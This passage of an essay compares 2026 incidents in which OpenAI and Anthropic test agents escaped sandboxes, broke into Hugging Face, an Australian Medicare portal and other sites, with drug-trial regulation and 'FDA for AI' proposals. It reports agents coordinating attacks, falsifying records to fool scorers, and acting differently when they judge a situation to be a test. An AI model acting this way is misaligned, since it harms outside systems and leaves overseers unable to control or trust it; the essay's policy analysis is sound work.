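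The first organisation lost credentials and had several hundred rows of a database exposed. In the second case, a model published harmful software on a public site, where 15 systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company that was never a target. In the third case, a model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic found the incidents on 23 and 24 July and sent notices on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

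### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, not to complete a hacking test. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The data included totals and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

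Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delays through documents tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not write to the responsible agency until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister announced the breach on 24 September and criticised the company's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

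| | Event | Developer found it | Developer notified those affected | Public announcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |

By the start of October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Some of those affected were much smaller than Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) describes a high school teacher's chemistry website that agents edited almost 30 times from May to July to leave links for one another. The UK government's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic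 and OpenAI models in its own tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

### Foreseen in kind, but not so soon

An escape from a sandbox is hardly an unforeseen harm, since developers build sandboxes to prevent escapes. OpenAI's technical report lists uncontrolled connections to the outside among the risks its controls addressed. Researchers had also known for a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to score well. In one example, a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, by the time METR called for independent inquiries into such behaviour, it had documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results.

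The developers misjudged when the danger would arrive. Anthropic explains that a test with only fictional targets can seem safe. This view was reasonable while models could do little damage outside the test, but it stopped being true before the companies changed their precautions. Anthropic's incidents were easy to foresee and prevent, because someone could have checked whether the test computers were online.

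The cooperation between agents comes closest to an unforeseen harm. OpenAI thinks it arose because the company had trained models to work together on some tasks, and the behavior carried over to tasks where the company had not allowed it. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her.

Even so, OpenAI had warnings. Agents left their first messages for one another in May, and later that month an internal team saw both the messages and unauthorised internet access. On 27 June an alarm led staff to one of the hacking tests, but they advised that it could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired it, closed the gaps it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in. The leaders handling the repair did not understand how much the agents had been communicating.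 In Jesse Gelsinger's gene therapy trial, too, information about earlier bad reactions did not reach everyone who needed it. OpenAI admits that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

Familiarity with a fault can also delay its disclosure. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack quickly because it treated the attack as a security breach. It had not announced its agents' activity on a public wiki because it considered this another example of *misalignment* (behaviour its developers did not intend), which it had already described in its research. This explanation, reported by SiliconANGLE, makes sense when a fault affects only the developer's own experiments, but much less sense once it affects other people's websites.

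### A trial on people who had not enrolled

The six men in the TGN1412 trial had volunteered, staff were watching them, and the drug could hurt only the people who received it. Hugging Face and the chemistry teacher had not volunteered, and they could not have consented to the risk because no one knew in advance whom an escaped agent would reach. Nobody running the tests was watching either party's systems for harm, and the developers learned who had been affected only afterwards.

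The tests also had less protection than ordinary use, whereas patients in early drug trials get far closer supervision than patients who later buy the drug at a pharmacy. OpenAI and Anthropic had removed safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI believes its own would have detected the attack as unsafe. Testing without safeguards makes sense because a filter can hide a dangerous ability that users may later find a way to unlock. But it also exposes outsiders to the model in its least restricted form, so staged exposure no longer starts with the smallest risk.

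Trials of risky drugs now start with one volunteer. If the developers had started with one agent, someone who read a full record of the first few runs might have noticed Anthropic's open connection. This precaution would have worked less well at OpenAI, where the most serious harm depended on the number of agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the message board to share discoveries. A single agent would have had no others to share with, so a small first stage could have looked harmless.

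A firm stopping rule would probably have helped more. If OpenAI had suspended the tests after the alarm on 27 June until someone had explained the agents' behaviour, the July attack might not have happened. Such a rule also has to work faster than it would in a drug trial, because an agent can do a great deal in two hours. California alleges that when another agent escaped on 20 September, OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before people intervened.

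### What a clean test record is worth

Under the rule of three, a drug company that sees no harm in 3,000 cases can exclude rates of harm above 1 in 1,000. The same number of harmless runs by an AI agent supports a much weaker conclusion, partly because the tests may not resemble the agent's later work. Even if testers had confirmed that OpenAI's agents behaved well in hacking exercises, they would have had no evidence of how the agents would behave on a research question about medical spending. Customers also connect agents to software and accounts that no tester has tried. Tests without safeguards can occasionally make a model look worse than it is, since they may reveal behaviour that the safeguards would stop in ordinary use.

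The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. Patients differ in their genes, age and health, so even a fairly common side effect usually affects only a minority of them. Agents running the same model share every parameter and tend to act alike in the same situation. Wijk and colleagues found that of 533 agents active on the message board as the Hugging Face attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in. The agents' notes show that they recognised the attack as wrong and outside their task, but they wanted to help the others.

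Suppose a fault appears in one run in 1,000. If the runs are independent, a test of 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of revealing the fault. Now suppose that the runs form ten batches of 300 agents, and that the agents in a batch either all fail or all behave well. If one batch in 1,000 fails, the average number of failures is the same as before, because each failing batch adds 300, but the test has only a 1% chance of revealing any.

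Real agents vary more than this. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the message board, and those that did had usually received an impossible task. But different models can also fail together. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model in the tests, took part in the attack alongside the research model. To judge how much they can conclude from their record, testers therefore need to count the different situations they have tried as well as the runs.

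### Models that recognise a test

A patient can't suppress a liver reaction during a drug trial, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones, using 1,000 examples from 61 sources. The best model reached an area under the curve of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. The models could often tell the difference when asked, but the study doesn't show that they used this ability to behave better in tests.

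Anthropic's incidents are further evidence of how models act on such judgements, and they include the opposite mistake, taking reality for a test. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing its harmful software would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, and went ahead. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on anyway. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic hopes that this reflects progress but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

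A model that adjusts its behaviour to suit a test may behave well in tests it recognises, which makes it look safer than it is. It may also behave recklessly in real situations that it mistakes for tests. Telling every model that its situation is real might reduce this second danger, but the statement would be false during tests, and models might learn to discount it.

Test recognition also weakens the statistical evidence. If a model recognises 80% of 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those, only 600 runs provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. A clean record then excludes rates of misbehaviour above 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000, and if the model recognises every test, the record excludes no rate at all. In practice, testers don't know what share of tests the model recognises, so they can't simply correct for it.

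The records may be unreliable. In the Hugging Face case, at least 20% of the agents the investigators studied showed a clear interest in altering the record of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified actions, though only on a small scale. The agents' notes show that the agents meant to deceive the automatic scorer, not people, but those records could also have misled a person who relied on them.

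Investigators learned much of this by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, but this reasoning may be becoming less informative. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested its next flagship model, Astra, the written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. If this continues, testers may be unable to tell whether a model that behaves well in a test would behave the same way outside it.

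### The pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused *reinforcement learning*, or training on scored attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Staff used the time to secure the research computers, attack them to look for weaknesses, and extend the monitoring. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones. Anthropic had stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review, and later paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records the halt in training.

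Uncertainty was part of the reason for these pauses. OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face, but it did not know how many similar incidents it had missed or which weaknesses remained. Waiting had some value because people learned from it. In August, staff reviewed billions of past runs and discovered the Medicare breach.

But they did not learn enough to prevent another agent from escaping on 20 September. By 25 September OpenAI had paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

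On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had failed internal tests for deception and for staying within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI was acting on a measured fault, as a drug company does when it abandons a compound that damages the liver in trials. The decision is good evidence that tests can stop a release even under commercial pressure. It doesn't show that concern about unforeseen harms would lead a developer to hold back a model that had passed every test.

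In November OpenAI opened its research to four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models hide what they are doing. Inc. Russia reports that the groups will be able to examine experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. But Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold some material for security or commercial reasons. By then the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was uncertain, though OpenAI had not linked this to the incidents.

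### Who has to be told

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most powerful models to report a *critical safety incident* to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

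The break-ins caused no physical injuries, so they do not meet the first test. A lawyer might argue that the agents' attempts to falsify their records meet the second, but would have to show that those attempts increased the risk of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune that the American transparency laws would not cover these events. OpenAI responded to criticism of its silence by promising a voluntary system for reporting such incidents.

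The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to report serious incidents without undue delay. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Hugging Face attack looks like such a breach. It is less clear that the duty applied, because the main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI had not put on the European market. The Medicare breach may have been too small to qualify.

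Under both laws the developer reports to an authority, but neither requires it to tell the outsider whose system its agent has entered. A quick message from the developer would help the owner of a small website more than a report to the government would, because the owner could check for damage and change any stolen passwords. By contrast, since the reforms that followed thalidomide, drug companies in the United States have had to report alarming side effects in their trials immediately, and the patients usually know they are ill.

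California sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws on public nuisance and unfair competition. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents when the state sued. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

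California is asking for up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe at most $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. California also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which could cost the company far more. In Australia, the Medicare breach has strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

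## Approval before release: the proposal of a drug-style regulator for AI

Reporting duties and lawsuits take effect after something has gone wrong. A drug regulator can act earlier, because a company may not sell a new drug until the regulator approves it. Since 2023 researchers, politicians and some heads of AI companies have proposed a similar arrangement for the most capable, or *frontier*, AI models, often calling it an "FDA for AI". The White House took up the comparison in 2026 and dropped it within weeks, but it then intervened in the release of two companies' models.

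Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as the power to require tests before a company takes a further step, combined with the power to veto that step based on the results. A regulator that can only require tests cannot block a release, whatever the tests find, and companies have to guess what would satisfy a regulator that can only refuse products.

### What approval depends on

Carpenter and Ezell identify several conditions that make this kind of regulation workable in medicine.

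| Condition | How medicine meets it |
| --- | --- |
| A definable product | The FDA regulates a particular molecule and registers it before human trials |
| Identifiable firms | Developing a drug is expensive, so the regulator knows who is doing it |
| Known kinds of harm with measurable rates | Researchers have studied the common injuries for decades, and trials are large enough for statistics |
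| Observable tests and development | The regulator follows trials at roughly the same time as the company, and insurers pay only for recognised products |
| Enforceability | Selling an unapproved drug is illegal, and a company that breaks the rules endangers its later applications |

Under the American drug law of 1906, officials could remove a drug from sale but could not block it beforehand. Drug science and the power to block drugs then developed together over several decades. Carpenter and Ezell therefore treat the conditions that AI does not meet today as obstacles that policy might overcome, not as proof that approval can never work.

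### Frontier models against these conditions

Frontier developers are easy to identify, because few companies can afford to train a leading model. But thousands of other companies build products on those models, and their choice of tools, instructions and safeguards also affects the danger. These companies are poorly placed to test a model because they usually know less about it than its developer does. AI also has no profession comparable to licensed doctors, who decide which patients get an approved drug and face lawsuits from patients if they prescribe carelessly.

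An AI product is much harder to define than a drug. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o more flattering but kept the same name. The regulator would soon have a long queue if every such change needed approval, but if no changes did, its approval would refer to a model that nobody was using. Change control plans like those for medical software help only with changes that a company can list in advance.

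Regulators also need evidence from comparable products before they can pool it. Thousands of patients who take the same molecule provide evidence about one product, but customers who connect a model to different software, or train it further, may each be using a slightly different one. Since the attack on Hugging Face depended on agents working together, a regulator might also have to test agents in groups.

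Approval before release can also come too late. An abandoned drug harms nobody, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that someone could steal the weights of an unreleased model. They ask whether developers should need permission for a large training run as well as for a release. The 2026 Hugging Face attack strengthens their case, because the most active model in it was one that OpenAI did not intend to release and so would never have submitted for approval.

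Outsiders can observe some of this work, because a large training run uses so much computing power that the companies supplying it would notice. Tests are easier to hide, and developers' records of them are often incomplete. Carpenter and Ezell compare the problem with banking, where American government agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners. Even honest reporting might not have helped in July 2026, because OpenAI took about a week to discover what its agents had done.

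A government can enforce its decisions against a company that hosts a model on its own servers, but it cannot recover published weights. Developers can also work in countries with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs, because harm from a model can spread across borders. They note that competition between countries does not always weaken regulation. Europe's drug rules were once laxer than America's, but many observers now consider them stricter.

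### Harms that nobody has thought to test for

Carpenter and Ezell suggest the most important obstacle may be the lack of well-defined risks. A drug regulator can't list every possible harm either, but it knows where to look for most of them. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors know how to measure the damage and how often it leads to a transplant or death. Nobody has comparable figures for the most serious harms a frontier model might cause.

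Red-teaming only partly fills the gap, because testers look for failures by acting out scenarios that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with *stress tests*, in which regulators calculate how a financial institution would fare in a crisis. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 financial crisis. Although a fall in house prices was easy to imagine, the testers failed to imagine how far prices could fall, so they did not include a severe enough drop.

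This is an example of what Taleb calls the *Lucretius problem*, the habit of treating the worst event on record as the worst that can happen. It is named after the Roman poet, who observed that a river seems the largest in the world to someone who has never seen a larger one.

A short safety record gives little protection against worse accidents. Suppose that the severity of each year's worst AI accident varies by chance, with no trend. After *m* years of records, the probability that the next *n* years will bring a worse accident than any so far is *n*/(*m* + *n*), because each of the *m* + *n* years is equally likely to contain the worst one. The public has used chatbots widely for about four years, so there would be an even chance of a worse accident in the next four. With 40 years of records, the chance over the next four years would be one in eleven. The real chance is probably higher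 if models become more capable or more widely used, and the formula doesn't estimate how much worse the accident would be.

Carpenter and Ezell want regulators to consider how people would respond to a disaster as it developed, as well as the worst imaginable scenario. They do not conclude that the worst scenario alone should decide the matter. Anyone can imagine a new technology ending the world, so a regulator who always acted on such scenarios would approve nothing.

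Testers can also go beyond a list of scenarios by reading complete records of what a model did and reporting anything strange. Carpenter and Ezell mention supplementing red-teaming with trials in realistic settings and research into a model's internal workings. A regulator could also require the developer to explain strange results before release. OpenAI had no such obligation when its testers had doubts about the new version of GPT-4o.

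### The case for a veto

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of a new liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, and shipped 633 crates of it. Nobody tested it for toxicity until patients began to die. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, compares American AI regulation with drug regulation before this disaster, because AI developers decided for themselves which tests to run.

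Advocates value the veto mainly because it makes companies produce knowledge. A company is usually willing to sell a product on weaker evidence than a regulator would accept, so the veto gives it a reason to do more tests and lets the regulator specify how to run them. Grant and Quiggin's model shows why this works even if nobody suspects a particular harm. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, likewise treated the information that drug regulation generates as one of its main benefits. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe Before Sale* (2023) also took the FDA as a model for AI.

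AI developers might have a stronger need than drug companies to keep the regulator's trust, because AI developers replace their leading models within months. A developer that misled the regulator about one model would soon need approval for the next.

Salvador bases his scheme mainly on how American regulators certify new types of aircraft. It applies to any model a company plans to train with more than a set amount of computing power. Before training, the company must describe the model, agree safety and security measures, and estimate how the model's abilities will develop. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the company plans an experiment to test each one. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator sets the legal conditions for its use and the safety measures that must continue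 after release.

The estimates made before training could help reveal unforeseen harms. If a half-trained model is much better at something than the company predicted, the company has misunderstood the model, even if nobody can yet say what danger follows. The regulator could stop the training until the company explains the difference. An unexpected peak on a chart could have been a similar warning when Huahai changed how it made valsartan.

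The list of requirements for release is less useful against unforeseen dangers, because the regulator can only write a requirement for a danger it has thought of. Salvador says that producing a complete list, and reliable experiments to go with it, is among the main difficulties of his scheme. He also accepts that computing power may be a poor way to choose which models to regulate, and that a company might use an unapproved model internally.

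### Delay, incumbents and capture

Critics of the proposal first point to the drug lag, the delay that the approval process adds before patients can get a drug. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a beta-blocker used to treat heart conditions. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that the delays to propranolol and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year.

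The harm from delaying an AI model's release depends on the length of the review. If officials hold every new model for 30 days, users remain a constant 30 days behind the best one. A review that took years, as drug trials do, would do far more harm, and the model would be out of date before anyone could use it. Even a short delay can be dangerous in computer security, since a model that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them. Giving defenders the model before its general release may reduce that danger.

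Approval also favours large companies, which can spread the cost over more sales. In June 2026, OpenAI called for compulsory testing before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons, because such a rule could keep cheaper Chinese open models out of the American market. A commercial motive doesn't make the proposal wrong, but a regulator should be wary of letting the largest developers choose the tests.

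*Capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, is a particular danger when only a few companies understand the technology. The regulator has to hire people with experience of frontier models, and many of them will have worked for those companies or hope to do so. Keeping the regulator weak does not remove the companies' influence, because they can also lobby the politicians who decide whether there will be any rules, as the events of May 2026 suggest.

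### The American episode of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the White House was considering a process for releasing such models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether testing would be compulsory. On 5 May the Commerce Department had announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did.

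On 21 May, President Trump was due to sign a draft order that gave the government access to a model for 90 days before launch, though companies could decline to take part. He postponed the signing that day, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the White House adviser David Sacks had each spoken to Trump in the hours before.

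On 2 June, Trump signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom officials help to choose. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some in the industry had wanted only 14 days.

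The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Sacks cited this provision the same day to deny that the order could become an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Just Security, an American legal publication, argues that the president could not have created a licensing system without a law to support it.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to Fable. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing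 System* concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank leans left, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), whose author had expected the order to work as compulsory pre-approval, reached a similar view in June.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the testing framework, but it did not publish the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still secret on 13 October, when Conner asked which models it covered and who could see it (2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

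On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and audits, which Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes as voluntary. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the promised controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The controls cover the harm seen in the summer's incidents. However, each company will hire its own auditor, and the announcement does not give auditors the power to stop a release.

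### A veto without published tests

The American arrangement does not meet Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation. Officials decided when the public could use GPT-5.6, but no law required tests, and nobody outside the process knows which results the decision depended on. Another developer could learn from the episode that it should stay on good terms with the government, but not which experiments to run, so the arrangement offers little of the knowledge that advocates expect from a veto.

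It also makes political misuse hard to detect. An analyst at the Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, warned that officials could use the process against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives his own party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuses it to the other party. The free-market James Madison Institute worries that officials could make approval conditional on changes to a model's outputs.

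Anthropic was already in conflict with the government when it lost the right to offer Fable. It had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The export controls may still have been legitimate, as the Center for American Progress accepts, but outsiders can't judge whether they were a punishment without knowing the criteria. By contrast, when Kelsey held up thalidomide, the law required her to tell Merrell what was missing from its application, so the company knew what evidence she wanted, even though it disliked the answer.

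A public standard would give a company something to appeal to in court, though officials could still apply it unfairly. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with compulsory disclosure of the reasons and review by judges.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act lets developers release the most capable general-purpose models without permission, but requires them to test the models, including by red-teaming, and to reduce any *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale dangers to the public. A developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model's training passes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

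Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are closer to the FDA's powers over a drug already on sale than to its power to refuse a new one. They work well for a hosted model whose fault appears slowly, since the developer can still switch it off. They are less useful if the harm is quick, because a company can reach hundreds of millions of users in a day and the Commission needs time to collect evidence. The Commission can require measures to reduce a systemic risk if its evaluation has raised a serious and well-founded concern, so somebody has to identify a danger first, as in the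 Commission's general statement of the precautionary principle.

### Which parts of drug regulation carry over

A duty to test would be worth having even though tests cannot find every harm. A regulator could have demanded simple checks that could have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy and the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests.

For dangerous experiments, the duty has to begin before the first test. An AI regulator could review plans for hacking tests as the FDA reviews plans for human trials, asking for proof that the test computers are isolated and a rule for when to stop the test. The American order offers officials access to a model before its developer releases it to partners, but that access would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

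Access for outside testers also carries over from medicine to AI, where it is in some ways easier to arrange. Several teams can examine the same model at once without recruiting patients, and each may think of something the others missed. They need the records of earlier tests as well as the model, because the developer may have dismissed an odd result that would worry someone else. But a model may detect that it is being tested, and a few weeks of testing is too short to reveal a harm that develops over months of use.

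The drug practice of staged release carries over to AI only if someone studies the results of each stage. The stated purpose of early access in the American order is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and the order does not mention looking for harm among the partners. GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in limited release before the government cleared it for a broad launch. That may have been long enough to repair some software, but if nobody was checking how the partners fared, the limited release gave them early access without serving as a trial.

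The power to halt a model works well for hosted systems, as the removal of Fable showed. It would work better if the reasons for halting a model were published, because other developers could then look for the same fault in their own models.

Approval means much less for AI than for drugs. When the FDA approves a drug, doctors know fairly well how often it causes its common side effects at a given dose. An AI regulator could truthfully say only that certain tests had found no serious problem in one version of a model. If officials called that model "proven safe", as Hassett proposed, customers might trust it with work that nobody had tested it on. It would be more honest for officials to grant provisional permission, which would lapse if the developer changed the model substantially and which they could suspend if the model did something that nobody could explain.

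Permission to publish a model's weights can't be provisional, because nobody can take the copies back. The argument for a veto before release is therefore strongest for open weights. But a national regulator also has the least control over open weights, since a developer in another country can publish them without the regulator's approval.
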